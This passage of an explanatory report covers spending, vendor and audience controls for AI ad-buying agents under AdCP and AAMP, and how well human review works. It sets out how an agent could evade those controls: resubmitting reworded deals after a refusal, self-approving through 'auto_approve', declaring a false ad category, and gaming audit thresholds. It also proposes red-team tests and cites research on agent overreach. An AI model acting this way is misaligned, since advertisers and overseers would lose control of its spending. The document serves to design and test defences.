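The system stops the $25,000 deal because only $20,000 remains. It approves the last deal because the amount fits and no policy prohibits non-cancellable commitments, so the purchase will appear in the audit log as following every rule. At a CPM of $10, $20,000 buys two million impressions. If the right to cancel is worth $1.50 per thousand impressions, as in the earlier example, the advertiser gives up $3,000 in value.

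The timing of the reports matters too. If the buying agent had proposed the $25,000 deal before reporting the first one, a governance agent that counted only reported spending would have approved both, and the campaign would have gone $5,000 over budget. The governance agent could avoid this by setting money aside as soon as it approves a deal. Mistaken reports are harder to prevent. If the buying agent reports $3,000 instead of $30,000, the plan will show $47,000 still available, so somebody should compare the plan with the sellers' invoices.

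The advertiser also has to control who can change the plan. If the buying agent has the credentials for `sync_plans`, it could register a new version with a budget of $80,000 and then pass every check. The finance department could hold those credentials instead.

By default, the seller sees only its own token and the records attached to it, not the advertiser's total budget. This helps in negotiations, since weak agents in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues lost money by revealing their budgets. A seller might still learn something from a refusal. If the governance agent rejects $25,000 and says that $20,000 would be acceptable, the seller can guess how much is left.

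### Rules that a language model interprets

An advertiser that wants to block the last deal can add a custom policy to its plan, such as "Never commit more than $10,000 without the right to cancel on two weeks' notice." AdCP stores policies as ordinary text, which governance agents read to judge each purchase. Its documentation describes these agents as language models. Whoever writes a policy can attach examples of compliant and noncompliant purchases. Each policy also has an enforcement level, typically "must" for laws and "should" for good practice. The advertiser would presumably want "must" here, even though its policy isn't a law.

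Written policies can cover terms that a simple program would miss. For example, a contract might use the phrase "both parties commit to the full term" instead of the word "non-cancellable." A language model would probably treat the two as equivalent, but a program searching for the word would let the contract through.

But the model can also be wrong. AdCP's *Interface CheckGovernanceResponse* lets the governance agent attach a confidence score to each problem it finds. In the documentation's examples, 0.95 means a purchase definitely violates a policy, and 0.6 means it might, depending on which people an audience segment contains. The advertiser has to decide how to handle purchases flagged at 0.6, because blocking them all would lose some good deals and allowing them all would let some bad ones through.

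Repeated attempts make a wrong approval more likely. After a refusal, the buying agent is supposed to find the failed rule, correct its request and try again. If the governance agent wrongly approved 5% of bad deals and its errors were independent, a buying agent that submitted ten reworded versions of the same bad deal would get at least one through about 40% of the time. Real errors would probably be related, so the figure is rough, but a limit on retries would be easy to add. For example, a person could take over after the second refusal.

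The governance agent can also evaluate only what it receives. AdCP sends it the full purchase request, but the cancellation terms may be in a PDF or in the agency's master agreement, in which case a better model wouldn't help. A stricter policy might solve this problem by rejecting any request that doesn't state a cancellation period. The buying agent would then have to find out the terms before it could buy.

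Brinsa also objects that when one agent checks another, their agreement means little if both have misunderstood the objective. Using models from different companies might reduce this risk. If the governance agent reads the seller's messages, they might persuade it as well as the buying agent, so it should probably see the terms of an offer without the sales pitch.

Advertisers can check some rules without a language model. AdCP's *Build a Governance Agent* mentions OPA and Cerbos, policy engines that apply rules written as code, as systems that could do this. Code is better for comparing numbers or dates, such as the remaining budget, the maximum CPM and the length of a commitment. The model can handle the terms that exist only as text.

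An advertiser's custom policies can add to the shared policies in AdCP's registry, which cover subjects such as alcohol advertising, but can't relax them. Version 3.1 similarly prevents a brand from weakening its parent company's restrictions.

### Sellers that don't take part

The seller's check protects the advertiser only if the seller supports it. AdCP 3.0 marks campaign governance as experimental, so it may change between 3.x releases with six weeks' notice. Sellers have to declare that they take part. With any other seller, only the buying agent's own check remains, and the agent could skip it. To prevent this, the advertiser could send every order through a gateway that blocks any without a valid approval.

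The current version of AdCP is 3.1, according to its *Release notes*. It requires sellers to verify the signed token, which is optional in 3.0. However, sellers can stay on 3.0 without changing anything, and the AdCP software kit for 3.1 was still in beta in July. An advertiser should therefore ask each seller which version it uses and whether it verifies tokens.

Version 3.1 also makes it clearer when each side commits. The buying agent can't book a draft proposal until the seller finalises it, which fixes the price and terms and holds the ad space. The buyer then accepts by calling `create_media_buy`. A procurement check would fit well between these two steps, because the terms are firm but the advertiser hasn't agreed to them yet. If the buyer later asks for a change that goes beyond the quote, the seller has to require a new quote.

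### Fixed code and human approval in AAMP

The latest finished version of AAMP is 2.3. According to TV Technology, any part of it that commits money is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same result. A language model can recommend a deal, but fixed code carries out the booking. A persuasive seller might therefore change the recommendation, but not the rules the code applies.

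How well fixed code controls spending depends on its rules, and AAMP's standard negotiating strategy still accepts the first price within its maximum. IAB Tech Lab's *Buyer Agent* lists a strategy that would make sellers compete, but only as planned work.

The Desk's *IAB Tech Lab updates AI advertising framework with AAMP 2.3* (2026) reported that version 2.3 also requires human approval for spending outside set values. Suppose the advertiser lets its agent book deals of up to $25,000 without approval. A person would review the $30,000 deal in the earlier example, but not the non-cancellable one for $20,000. The agent could also book two $20,000 deals with the same publisher without review. The advertiser can reduce both problems by applying the limit to total purchases from each seller and by sending every non-cancellable deal to a person.

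Under Brinsa's proposed test for approval gates, a campaign should not be able to go live before a person approves it, and the system should ask again if anyone makes a significant change after approval. IAB Tech Lab's *Buyer Guide Overview* describes a gate that should pass the first part of this test. The campaign waits until a person approves some or all of the agent's recommendations. If nobody approves any, the agent books nothing.

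But the same guide describes a setting called `auto_approve`, which skips the review and is meant for testing. It is off by default, according to IAB Tech Lab's *Bookings API*, but it is part of the request that starts a booking. If the buying agent can write that request, it may be able to approve its own deals. A company that uses IAB Tech Lab's code should remove the setting from its live system or make sure only a person can change it.

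Controls on moving money within a campaign are weaker. IAB Tech Lab's *Budget Pacing* does not require approval for this step by default, so the software can apply a proposed change automatically. The furniture retailer's agent could move €10,000 from online video to television without anyone's approval. This may be acceptable if both channels have cancellable deals, but if the video money is already committed to a publisher, the retailer could end up paying for both.

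Publishers can add a similar approval step to their seller agents, but unless they turn it on, the software applies the agent's decisions automatically. IAB Tech Lab's *Approval & Human-in-the-Loop*, from April, lists approval rules based on a deal's value as a planned feature of the seller agent. Its sample approval request shows the buyer's name, the product, a CPM of $32.50, a deal value of $162,500 and the agent's recommendation. A reviewer on the buying side would also need to know whether the advertiser can cancel and what happens if the publisher delivers too few impressions.

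### Approved vendors and registered agents

Large companies often keep a list of suppliers that their legal and procurement staff have vetted. The buying agent in AAMP 2.3 can check such a list on the IAB Diligence Platform, a compliance service that IAB Tech Lab runs with SafeGuard Privacy. The agent removes unapproved sellers from the search results and checks again before it creates a deal. If the service is unavailable, the purchase stops. According to IAB Tech Lab's *IAB Diligence Platform*, the advertiser can choose to block a seller that isn't on the list at all, allow it with a warning, or allow it without one.

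This is one of the stronger controls in either standard, because the agent can't override it. But it is off by default, which PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices* explains as a way to spare companies that don't need the extra compliance work. If someone turns on enforcement but forgets to enter the access key, the software skips the check and continues buying, leaving only a warning in its log. The agent also stores each result for 15 minutes by default, so it could still buy from a seller shortly after the company withdrew its approval.

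The Agent Registry only identifies who operates an agent. PPC Land (2026) reports that IAB Tech Lab checks a company's domain name, legal entity and privacy compliance ID, and tests whether the agent's web address works. These checks should help a buyer avoid an impostor that claims to represent a well-known broadcaster. In March, however, only one of the ten entries, from PubMatic, had a privacy compliance ID.

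A registered seller can still exaggerate its audience or charge too much. The Diligence Platform doesn't prevent this either, because a company may have approved a seller based on how it handles personal data without examining its prices.

These checks will matter more if agents start buying from many more publishers. Barnaby Edwards, a marketing director at IAB Tech Lab, estimates that a media team has time to consider 10 or 20 publishers for a campaign, while agents could consider hundreds. Rijo (2026), in *IAB Tech Lab gives industry until October 22 to weigh in*, reports this as an argument for the OpenProposal format. The advertiser would never have dealt with most of those publishers. A strict vendor gate would block any it hadn't vetted, and the agent would lose much of its advantage. An advertiser might compromise by letting its agent make small, cancellable purchases from new sellers,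 but the gate's settings don't distinguish purchases by size or by whether they can be cancelled.

### What OpenProposal would add

OpenProposal, the main part of AAMP 3.0, could make bad terms easier for software to find. Its draft has separate fields for the price, the guaranteed results, the company that measures them and the remedy if the seller delivers less than it promised. The retailer whose sale ends in December could therefore set a rule that rejects any offer to compensate it with extra impressions in January. If the contract were a PDF, someone would have to read it to notice the problem.

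Rijo explains that the draft also requires every item for sale to include its own price and conditions, so that an agent doesn't misread a price from another part of the proposal. Sellers can refer to standard definitions in a catalogue while making an offer, but once both sides agree, the proposal must contain the actual values. This should help settle disputes about what the advertiser bought.

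Negotiation would also change, because the seller publishes its options and the buying agent selects from them or enters values within set limits, such as the budget and dates. The agent needs the seller's consent only for the deadline for delivering the ads, a hold on the ad space and changes to the guaranteed results. An agent that bargains badly would have fewer chances to overpay, but a good negotiator would also have less room to get a discount, because the seller decides which options to offer.

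Filling in a field doesn't prove that the information in it is true. If a seller guarantees 75% viewability and also chooses the measurement company, the advertiser should check whether that company is independent. The draft includes lists of campaigns that an offer suits or doesn't suit, but says that buyers' software shouldn't use them to match offers to campaigns. This is sensible, because sellers have an incentive to say that their ad space suits most campaigns.

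None of this is ready for real campaigns. IAB Tech Lab took comments on the draft until 22 October and warned companies not to build live systems that depend on it. It was still a draft on 20 November, according to Brinsa.

### Which bad terms the controls would stop

| Problem | Control that could stop it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Spending more than the total budget | A platform cap or an AdCP plan | Every purchase goes through it |
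| A CPM above the reservation price | The maximum price in AAMP's negotiation code | The advertiser sets a realistic maximum |
| An unnecessarily high CPM below the maximum | Human approval, at best | The reviewer knows what similar space costs |
| No right to cancel | An AdCP policy or human approval | The request includes the cancellation terms |
| A lost rebate | An AdCP policy or human approval | Someone supplies the framework agreement and a spending forecast |
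| Poor viewability or a weak remedy for under-delivery | A rule that checks OpenProposal's fields | IAB Tech Lab finishes the standard and sellers use it |
| A seller that the company hasn't vetted | AAMP's vendor gate | Someone switches it on and configures it correctly |
| Hidden fees or no right to audit | Human approval | The reviewer has read the master agreement |

Price provenance, the other main addition in AAMP 2.3, addresses invented prices. Controls for most of the remaining problems need information that today's purchase requests may not contain. The lost rebate is probably the hardest to control. A rule could block any purchase outside the framework agreement until the retailer has reached its rebate threshold, but it would also block good deals in a year when the retailer was certain to miss it.

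An advertiser that uses both standards can overspend its budget, because an AdCP plan counts only the purchases reported to it. If one agent buys through AdCP and another through AAMP, each could spend $50,000 from the same $50,000 budget. The advertiser needs one balance that covers both, perhaps in its finance system.

### How well the controls work

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of either standard's spending controls. PPC Land reports that IAB Tech Lab's agents have passed nearly 5,000 unit tests, which check that small pieces of code do what their author intended. Such tests can show that the software correctly compares a price with the maximum, but they provide little evidence of whether an agent will bypass the comparison or sign a bad contract within the price limit.

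AdCP provides test scripts that developers can run on their own governance agents. If a developer leaves out a required component, the scripts skip the important steps and the run appears to succeed, but AdCP's grader counts it as a failure. AdCP's automatic checks don't yet run the behavioural tests on the sample code it recommends copying. They only look for certain kinds of programming error, because AdCP hasn't built the simulated server that the behavioural tests need.

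An advertiser can test these controls itself in a few days, with a test account and a cooperative seller. The advertiser replaces the agent's instructions with an order to buy regardless of the rules, since the controls have to work even when the agent is trying to get past them. The agent then attempts two simultaneous purchases that together exceed the budget, a non-cancellable deal just below the approval threshold, a purchase from an unapproved seller, and a change to an order that a person has already approved. If any of these orders reaches the seller's booking system, the advertiser has found a gap it can fix before running a real campaign.

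## Controls on whom an agent can reach

A platform can enforce a spending cap because it knows both the cap and the price of each order. It usually can't directly enforce a limit on advertising to people who are behind on their bills, because it doesn't know who they are. Companies have to use indirect controls instead. They can restrict the data an agent uses to choose an audience, check the audience before the campaign starts, or measure who actually saw the ads.

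### Restricting the data

The simplest way to stop an agent from choosing a segment like "Credit Crunched" is to leave that segment out of the catalogue. The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), an association of US advertising technology companies, recommends something similar for tools that build audiences from plain-language descriptions. In July 2026 guidance, it suggested removing sensitive topics from the source data, filtering out requests that mention them, or both (NAI, 2026).

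Removing sensitive audience segments is a stronger measure than filtering audience descriptions. A filter might block "people in debt" but allow "people who would welcome flexible payments", and a model could match both descriptions to the same low-income segments. If those segments are removed, the wording matters much less. But a "recent movers" segment would probably remain available under both measures, even if 30% of the people in it were under financial stress.

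NAI's guidance is voluntary and comes from the industry it covers. Many of its recommendations are only to "consider" a step. NAI also doesn't intend it to add controls for established optimisation tools, although the experiments that found skewed delivery all tested conventional ad platforms. A company could follow the guidance and still let its older bidding software move a loan campaign towards people in debt.

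Advertisers must follow the rules of the platforms they use. Google's *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising* limits advertisers in "sensitive interest categories" to ready-made audiences that Google configures without sensitive signals. These advertisers cannot use audiences they build themselves, such as customer lists and lookalikes. There are 21 sensitive interest categories, including gambling and "negative financial status", according to PPC Land's *Google tightens Demand Gen and Discovery ad serving for sensitive categories* (2026).

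Google's *Personalized advertising*, an earlier version of the policy, bases the financial category on the principle that ads shouldn't exploit people's "difficulties or struggles". Its examples include predatory loans, bankruptcy services, unemployment resources and support with debt. A predatory lender and a debt-advice charity therefore face the same restriction, and neither can use lookalikes to find more people like those it already serves.

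In that version, "targeting" also includes choosing whom to leave out, so a lender couldn't exclude a segment of people in financial difficulty to keep its ads away from them.

Google has a separate policy, also titled *Personalized advertising*, for its advertising software and the code that publishers put on their sites. It prohibits targeting people because they have a low credit rating, have high debts or have visited a gambling site. For example, a betting company can't use this software to advertise free bets across the internet to people who lost money on its site the night before.

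These rules have gaps. For ordinary loans, Google's listed restrictions apply only in the United States and Canada, where advertisers can't target by age, gender, parental status, marital status or ZIP code. A mainstream lender in Europe could probably still build lookalike audiences from its past applicants. Google has also relaxed its gambling rule, announcing in *Update to the Personalized ads policy (November 2024)* (2024) that it would allow personalised ads for social casino apps, which imitate casino games without paying out money.

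Publishers also have to decide which of their pages reveal financial trouble. In Raptive's *How to correctly tag negative financial status-related content*, articles about filing for bankruptcy or finding welfare services count, while articles about budget meals and low-fee credit cards don't. Each decision is reasonable, but an agent could still find many people who are short of money among the readers of articles about budget meals.

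Meta's *Special Ad Categories* requires advertisers to declare whether a campaign promotes housing, employment, or financial products and services, and the targeting rules depend on that declaration. Campaigns in these categories generally can't select people by age or gender, target an area with a radius of less than 15 miles in the US, or use lookalike audiences. The only interests they can target are those Meta has approved in advance. The rules apply to US advertisers and to anyone advertising in the US, Canada or certain parts of Europe, according to Meta's *Discriminatory Practices*.

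Without lookalike audiences, the loop in the loan example couldn't run on Meta as described. But Meta's own software still predicts who will respond to each ad, so some drift could continue.

A buying agent could also avoid the restrictions by declaring the wrong category. The software that creates the campaign fills in this field, and entering `NONE` keeps every targeting option available, so an agent that was behind on its goal would have a reason to choose it. Meta uses human reviewers and machine learning to look for mislabelled campaigns and may pause them, but an advertiser can prevent the problem by setting the category itself and denying the agent permission to change it.

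### Checking the audience before launch

NAI advises companies to keep a list of sensitive campaign types that may need extra review before an AI-generated audience is used. Its examples include health, housing, employment, credit, debt relief, financial distress and campaigns directed at minors.

The reviewer should ask whether the audience could be a proxy for a sensitive trait, even unintentionally. For low-risk campaigns, NAI suggests looking at a segment's composition, comparing its label with a list of sensitive categories or checking a sample of the tool's output. A label check would pass "recent movers" even if the segment were a proxy for financial stress. A composition check could reveal this, but only if the reviewer had an estimate of the share of these movers under financial stress and compared it with the share in the whole population.

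A check at launch can also go out of date. NAI recommends retesting after changes to the model, the prompt or the source data, and periodically in between, because the people in a segment can change even when the software doesn't. In the loan example, the first week's audience would pass because 10% of it is under stress, the same share as in the population. By the second week the share is 25%. An agent that builds a new audience every week therefore needs each one checked.

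NAI's advice on contracts is weaker. NAI suggests that a vendor might ask customers to promise not to intentionally target prohibited sensitive categories, even through proxies. Targeting drift is unintentional, so it wouldn't break that promise. A promise to measure the audience and stop above an agreed limit would be more useful.

AdCP has a firmer rule for a few subjects. In the May 2026 version of its code library, a campaign plan that includes the policy category for fair lending, fair housing, fair employment or pharmaceutical advertising is invalid unless it requires human review. The same rule applies to plans that include AdCP's policy on high-risk uses under the EU AI Act. Ordinary code can enforce this, so a buying agent can't avoid it by arguing.

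The rule works only if someone labels the campaign correctly, because AdCP matches its policies to the categories that a plan declares. If the furniture retailer's plan doesn't declare lending, a sofa offer with no payments until spring won't trigger the review. Betting isn't one of the four categories, although the same library has industry codes for sports betting and casinos.

| Campaign | Can it use lookalikes on Google? | Is it in a special category on Meta? | Does AdCP require human review? | Does NAI name it as sensitive? |
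|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-cost loan | Not if Google considers the loan predatory | Yes | Yes, if labelled as lending | Yes |
| Betting | No | No | No | No |
| Furniture with deferred payment | Probably | Only if Meta treats the ad as one for credit | Only if labelled as lending | Only if someone treats it as credit |

The furniture campaign has the least protection because furniture is an ordinary product, and the risk comes from the payment terms and the people who see them. An advertiser could add its own rule requiring review of any plan with a gambling or finance code and any ad that mentions credit or delayed payment. This rule would catch the sofa offer but miss an ad for cheap shoes that reached mostly people in debt, though that ad would probably do much less harm.

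### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The best-documented attempt to control who actually sees ads came out of a lawsuit. In June 2022, the US government accused Meta of discriminating in the delivery of housing ads, partly because its algorithms relied on legally protected traits. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, summarises the settlement a court approved later that month. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty, stopped using its "Special Ad Audience" tool for housing ads, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

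VRS compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. VRS calculates each group's share of all the impressions that this audience received, and its share of the impressions of the ad in question. It then adds up the differences, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, and halves the total:

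variance = ½ × the sum of |eligible share − delivered share| over all groups

In an example from Imana and colleagues, men and women each account for 50% of eligible impressions, but men receive 40% of the ad's impressions and women 60%. The variance is half the sum of the two 10-point differences, or 10%. To remove it, Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's impressions from women to men.

Meta makes the correction through its auctions, where an ad's total value is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the viewer will respond, plus a score for the ad's quality. VRS applies a multiplier to the bid. Suppose an ad has a bid of $20, a 1% chance of a response and a quality score worth $0.05. Its total value is $0.25, so it loses to a rival worth $0.28. If the ad has been reaching too few people like the viewer, VRS might multiply the bid by 1.2. The total then rises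 to $0.29 and the ad wins.

The part of the system that chooses whether to raise or lower the bid receives the latest variance figures and an embedding that summarises the viewer, but not the viewer's gender or race. It predicts which change will reduce the variance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reasonably objects that, if the system works, the effect is the same as using the traits directly. The paper doesn't treat this as a reason to abandon the system, but it means that leaving a trait out of the inputs gives only limited privacy.

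In January 2023, Meta and the government agreed on targets for the share of housing ads with a variance of no more than 10% or 5%. The consultancy Guidehouse checked the results. Guidehouse's *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024, when Meta met every target. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
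| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% of ads | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Nearly a third of these ads still had a variance by estimated race of more than 5%. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because Guidehouse calculated its figures from totals Meta supplied. Meta also proposed Guidehouse for the job and paid for its work, with the government's consent. Guidehouse tested the method on artificial data but didn't run ads of its own.

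Imana and colleagues found several loopholes in the targets. An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could reach the targets mainly by correcting small campaigns. The targets also count impressions rather than people, so showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women would count as reaching more women. Meta could also reduce the variance by showing an ad to fewer men without showing it to more women. The settlement allows all of this, although that isn't evidence that Meta did it on purpose.

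In their experiments, VRS reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, and advertisers paid the difference. When the researchers instead split an ad's budget into separate campaigns for different groups, they reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost.

It is unclear whether VRS is still running. The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Its case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no Guidehouse report after the one covering mid-2024. Meta's special ad categories are still in force, but neither Meta nor the government seems to have said publicly what happened to VRS after the oversight period.

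### Auditing a campaign for financial stress

An advertiser could measure financial stress in a similar way, but it would need a different baseline because VRS compares an ad's viewers with the audience the advertiser selected. In the fourth week of the loan example, 75% of the selected audience is under stress, so the variance would be zero if 75% of the ad's viewers were too.

The reference population therefore has to be independent of the agent's choices. Corpus and Koenecke compared their state agency's campaign with the state's population, which was half male and half female. The furniture retailer could use all adults in its delivery area. The choice is harder for a lender, which could use all adults or only people with loans. If 10% of all adults are under financial stress but 20% of people with loans are, a campaign whose audience is 18% stressed looks worrying compared with all adults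 but normal compared with borrowers. The lender should choose before the campaign starts, or it will be tempted to pick whichever population makes the results look better.

Next, the advertiser needs to estimate what share of the people it reached are under stress, which it can do from a random sample. Guidehouse gives 385 people as the minimum for a margin of error of five percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. In the second week of the loan example, when 25% of the audience is under stress, a sample of that size would typically give a range of about 21% to 29%.

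The tolerance has to allow for chance. Suppose the lender stops the campaign if the measured share exceeds 15%. A campaign whose true share was still 10% would exceed that limit about one week in 25 with a sample of 100 people, and almost never with a sample of 385. With either sample size, the lender would usually stop the drifting campaign in its second week.

If the advertiser uses a statistical model to identify stressed people instead of asking them, it also has to correct for the model's mistakes. Suppose the model identifies 60% of stressed people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. When the true share is 10%, the model reports 15%. When the true share rises to 25%, it reports only 22.5%, so the increase looks half as large as it is. The advertiser can recover the true share with a simple formula:

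true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the second week, this gives (0.225 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10), or 25%. Even a fairly inaccurate model can therefore be useful for measuring a whole audience if someone has tested its error rates. The formula fails if the model flags stressed people no more often than it flags others. Its result can also be wrong if the agent has found an unusual group on which the model makes more mistakes.

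Some people will have no label. VRS leaves people of unknown gender out of its calculation of gender variance, but users without labels may be more likely than others to be poor. If 20% of an audience is unlabelled and 12% of the rest is under stress, the true share could be anywhere from 9.6% to 29.6%. An audit that left them out would report 12%, and the campaign would continue.

The campaign then needs a shut-off. NAI recommends one that has been tested and can respond as fast as the agent acts, which usually means automatic triggers as well as a button for staff. It also recommends logs that let an investigator reconstruct what the agent did and what instructions it had. However, the shut-off can't respond to a targeting error until an audit finds it. The furniture retailer spends about €33,000 a week, so with weekly measurements it could spend that much on the wrong audience before the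 campaign stopped. It could reduce this risk by starting with a smaller budget and increasing it after each successful audit.

Correcting the audience is harder than stopping the campaign. Corpus and Koenecke reduced their campaign's gender skew by splitting the budget. Their design included people whose gender Google couldn't infer, and it cost less than more detailed demographic targeting. But a lender can't split its Google campaign between people with and without heavy debts, because Google prohibits targeting on that basis. It could instead return to a broad audience, or reward its agent for reach rather than applications.

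The tolerance should also depend on the offer. A debt-advice charity needs a minimum share of people under stress rather than a maximum. A betting company would need to measure signs of gambling harm, since someone can have a gambling problem without yet being in debt.

### Measuring stress without listing people in debt

Auditing a campaign requires some information about people's finances. With a file of people in debt, an auditor could check how many of them saw the ads. Data brokers sold files like that to lenders, and an agent with access to one could use it to find the people it was supposed to avoid. Google's policy on its advertising software also bans collecting audience data based on negative financial status, so the advertiser would probably have to keep the measurement separate from Google's tools.

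Meta faced a similar problem with race, which it doesn't record for its users. It estimates race from surnames and postcodes for a sample of the eligible audience, normally 6,000 people. It adds random noise to the group totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them. The noise has little effect on big campaigns. A random error of 20 impressions changes a group's share by two percentage points if an ad has 1,000 impressions, but by 0.002 points if it has a million.

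Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to how certain Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group. Meta uses a threshold of 50%. An estimate of financial stress would need a similar threshold. Because the advertiser could change the result by adjusting this threshold, the advertiser should fix it in advance too.

An advertiser can infer little about debt from people's surnames, but it can infer more from where they live. In their audit of education ads, Imana and colleagues estimated viewers' race from the region where an ad appeared. An advertiser could similarly compare delivery in regions where many households are behind on their bills with delivery in otherwise similar regions where few are. This requires no data about individuals, but it would miss an agent that targeted the households behind on their bills within each region.

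Asking people directly is probably the best option for an advertiser that can afford it. An independent research company could recruit a panel whose members agree to share the ads they see and answer questions about their finances. Ali and colleagues used a panel of 132 people to study exposure to problematic ads on Facebook, so the method is practical. However, a single campaign might reach only a few members of a panel that small. People in serious financial difficulty may also be less willing to take part, which would make the campaign look safer than it is.

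Whichever method the advertiser chooses, the buying agent shouldn't see the individual answers or the exact percentage of people in debt in each audience. An agent that received those percentages could try many audiences and learn which contained the most people in debt. It could also learn to stay at 14.9% when the limit is 15%. The research company can keep the data and send the agent only an instruction to continue or stop.

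## Human approval and legal responsibility

Some bad deals get past every guardrail because nobody wrote a rule against them or because the terms are in a document the software never receives. A person can review each deal before it becomes binding, but this takes time and people miss things. People in the advertising industry disagree about how much a person should approve and whether agents should handle transactions at all.

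### How much to leave to the agent

The most cautious buyers do not let agents handle transactions. In Digiday's *The case against AI agents for programmatic ad buying*, Christopher Francia of the agency Attention Arc argues that setting up and activating a campaign involves too many variables for a language model, which may invent something or meet a condition nobody anticipated. A mistake of one decimal place could be financially catastrophic, and a person would lose their job over it. Francia still finds AI useful for suggesting audiences, summarising results and copying a campaign template ten times with small changes, all of which a person can check before any money is spent.

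Georgia-Pacific, an American maker of paper and building products, has a different reason for waiting. Paras Shah, its senior director of digital media, told Digiday in August 2026 that online advertising contains too much waste, and that an agent would only repeat wasteful purchases. The company has spent two years cutting the number of SSPs it uses, scoring ad space before it bids and tightening control over whom it buys from. Shah would consider using buying agents after that work.

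Digiday's *‘Waste in the system’* also quotes a reply from Mateusz Jędrocha, chief product officer at the advertising technology company Adlook. Jędrocha agrees that automating a wasteful task gives poor results, but thinks the value of agents lies in doing more than people already do. An agent that ranked offers by quality-adjusted cost might remove some of the waste. It would first need reliable measurements, which Georgia-Pacific's preparations should help provide.

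WPP Media has called keeping a human in the loop "non-negotiable", but its detailed position stops short of requiring people to approve every action. WPP Media's *Establishing Trusted Standards for Agentic Video Buying* calls for approval thresholds and accountable human oversight of "high-impact financial or activation decisions", which leaves room for an agent to take smaller steps alone. The company also expects its tests to show whether people or agents decide better at each stage, according to Digiday's *‘Humans at the helm, agents in the loop’*.

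The best argument for requiring human approval for everything is that people know things nobody wrote down. A planner who has worked with a client for years may notice that a deal would lose the client a rebate, even if no policy mentions rebates. Human approval also makes someone accountable for the decision.

AdCP lets agents act alone within enforced limits, although an advertiser can still require a person to review every purchase. When agents act alone, people focus on writing the plan, and software applies the same checks to every purchase. An agent negotiating with hundreds of publishers wouldn't have to wait for a manager's approval while an offer expired.

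### What a review is worth

The best approval policy depends on how much a rare error costs, how long a review takes and how often the reviewer notices a problem. Suppose an agent books 500,000 impressions at a CPM of $10, or $5,000 per booking. Once in a thousand bookings, it misplaces a decimal point and pays a CPM of $100. Each such mistake costs an extra $45,000, an average of $45 per booking.

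At $60 an hour for the reviewer's time, a five-minute review costs $5. That is well worth paying if the reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes, which saves an average of $27 per booking, but not if the reviewer catches only 5%, which saves $2.25.

A maximum CPM of $15 in the booking software would catch every one of these mistakes at almost no cost. A spending cap would also prevent an agent from spending a quarter's budget in a weekend, a fear reported in Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying*. So the most frightening errors are often the easiest to prevent without a reviewer. Reviewers are more useful for problems that code can't easily recognise, such as an unusual cancellation clause, but those are also harder for people to spot.

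A person who spent five minutes on each deal could review 96 in an eight-hour day without a break. A company that expected more deals than that would have to hire more reviewers, shorten the reviews or let some deals through unreviewed.

### How well people review an agent's work

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, so professional expertise probably doesn't fully protect against it. The bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

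The largest recent test of human approval comes from Anthropic, whose programming agent Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid developers and didn't tell them which behaviour it was testing. According to Hyrax, the developers stopped a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

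The developers also became less careful, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. If a media buyer's attention declined similarly, reviewing the $5,000 bookings would save $7.65 each at the start of a session and $2.25 by the end. At some point in between, the reviews would start to cost more than they saved.

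Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automatic review the default on several of its plans, and it benefits when customers let its agent run longer. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the classifier still misses 11% of dangerous commands, and he worries more about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and click through individual prompts by reflex. An advertiser might therefore get more careful reviews by asking a person to judge a few complete deals instead of every small budget change.

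People did better in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When asked to approve actions case by case, participants allowed 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%). This result differs so much from Anthropic's that neither is a good estimate of how a media buyer would perform.

The same experiment tested an approach similar to AdCP's custom policies, in which users wrote permission rules in advance. In an initial sample of 94 people, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did. Only 16 of the 94 wrote policies, so the true gap could be from about 10 to 40 points. Procurement staff might well write better rules than these participants, but even perfect enforcement doesn't block overreach that the rules' author forgot to cover.

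Reviewers find it especially hard to notice errors in work that looks correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent on programming tasks in which its work was correct, visibly broken or defective in ways that were not obvious. When they missed the hidden defects, they were often highly confident. Some made only general checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. Reviewers might likewise approve a media contract with the right price and dates but a useless remedy for under-delivery.

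A clearer display doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. The third user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. Reviewers would probably tell their company that such a screen helped, even if it had not made them more accurate.

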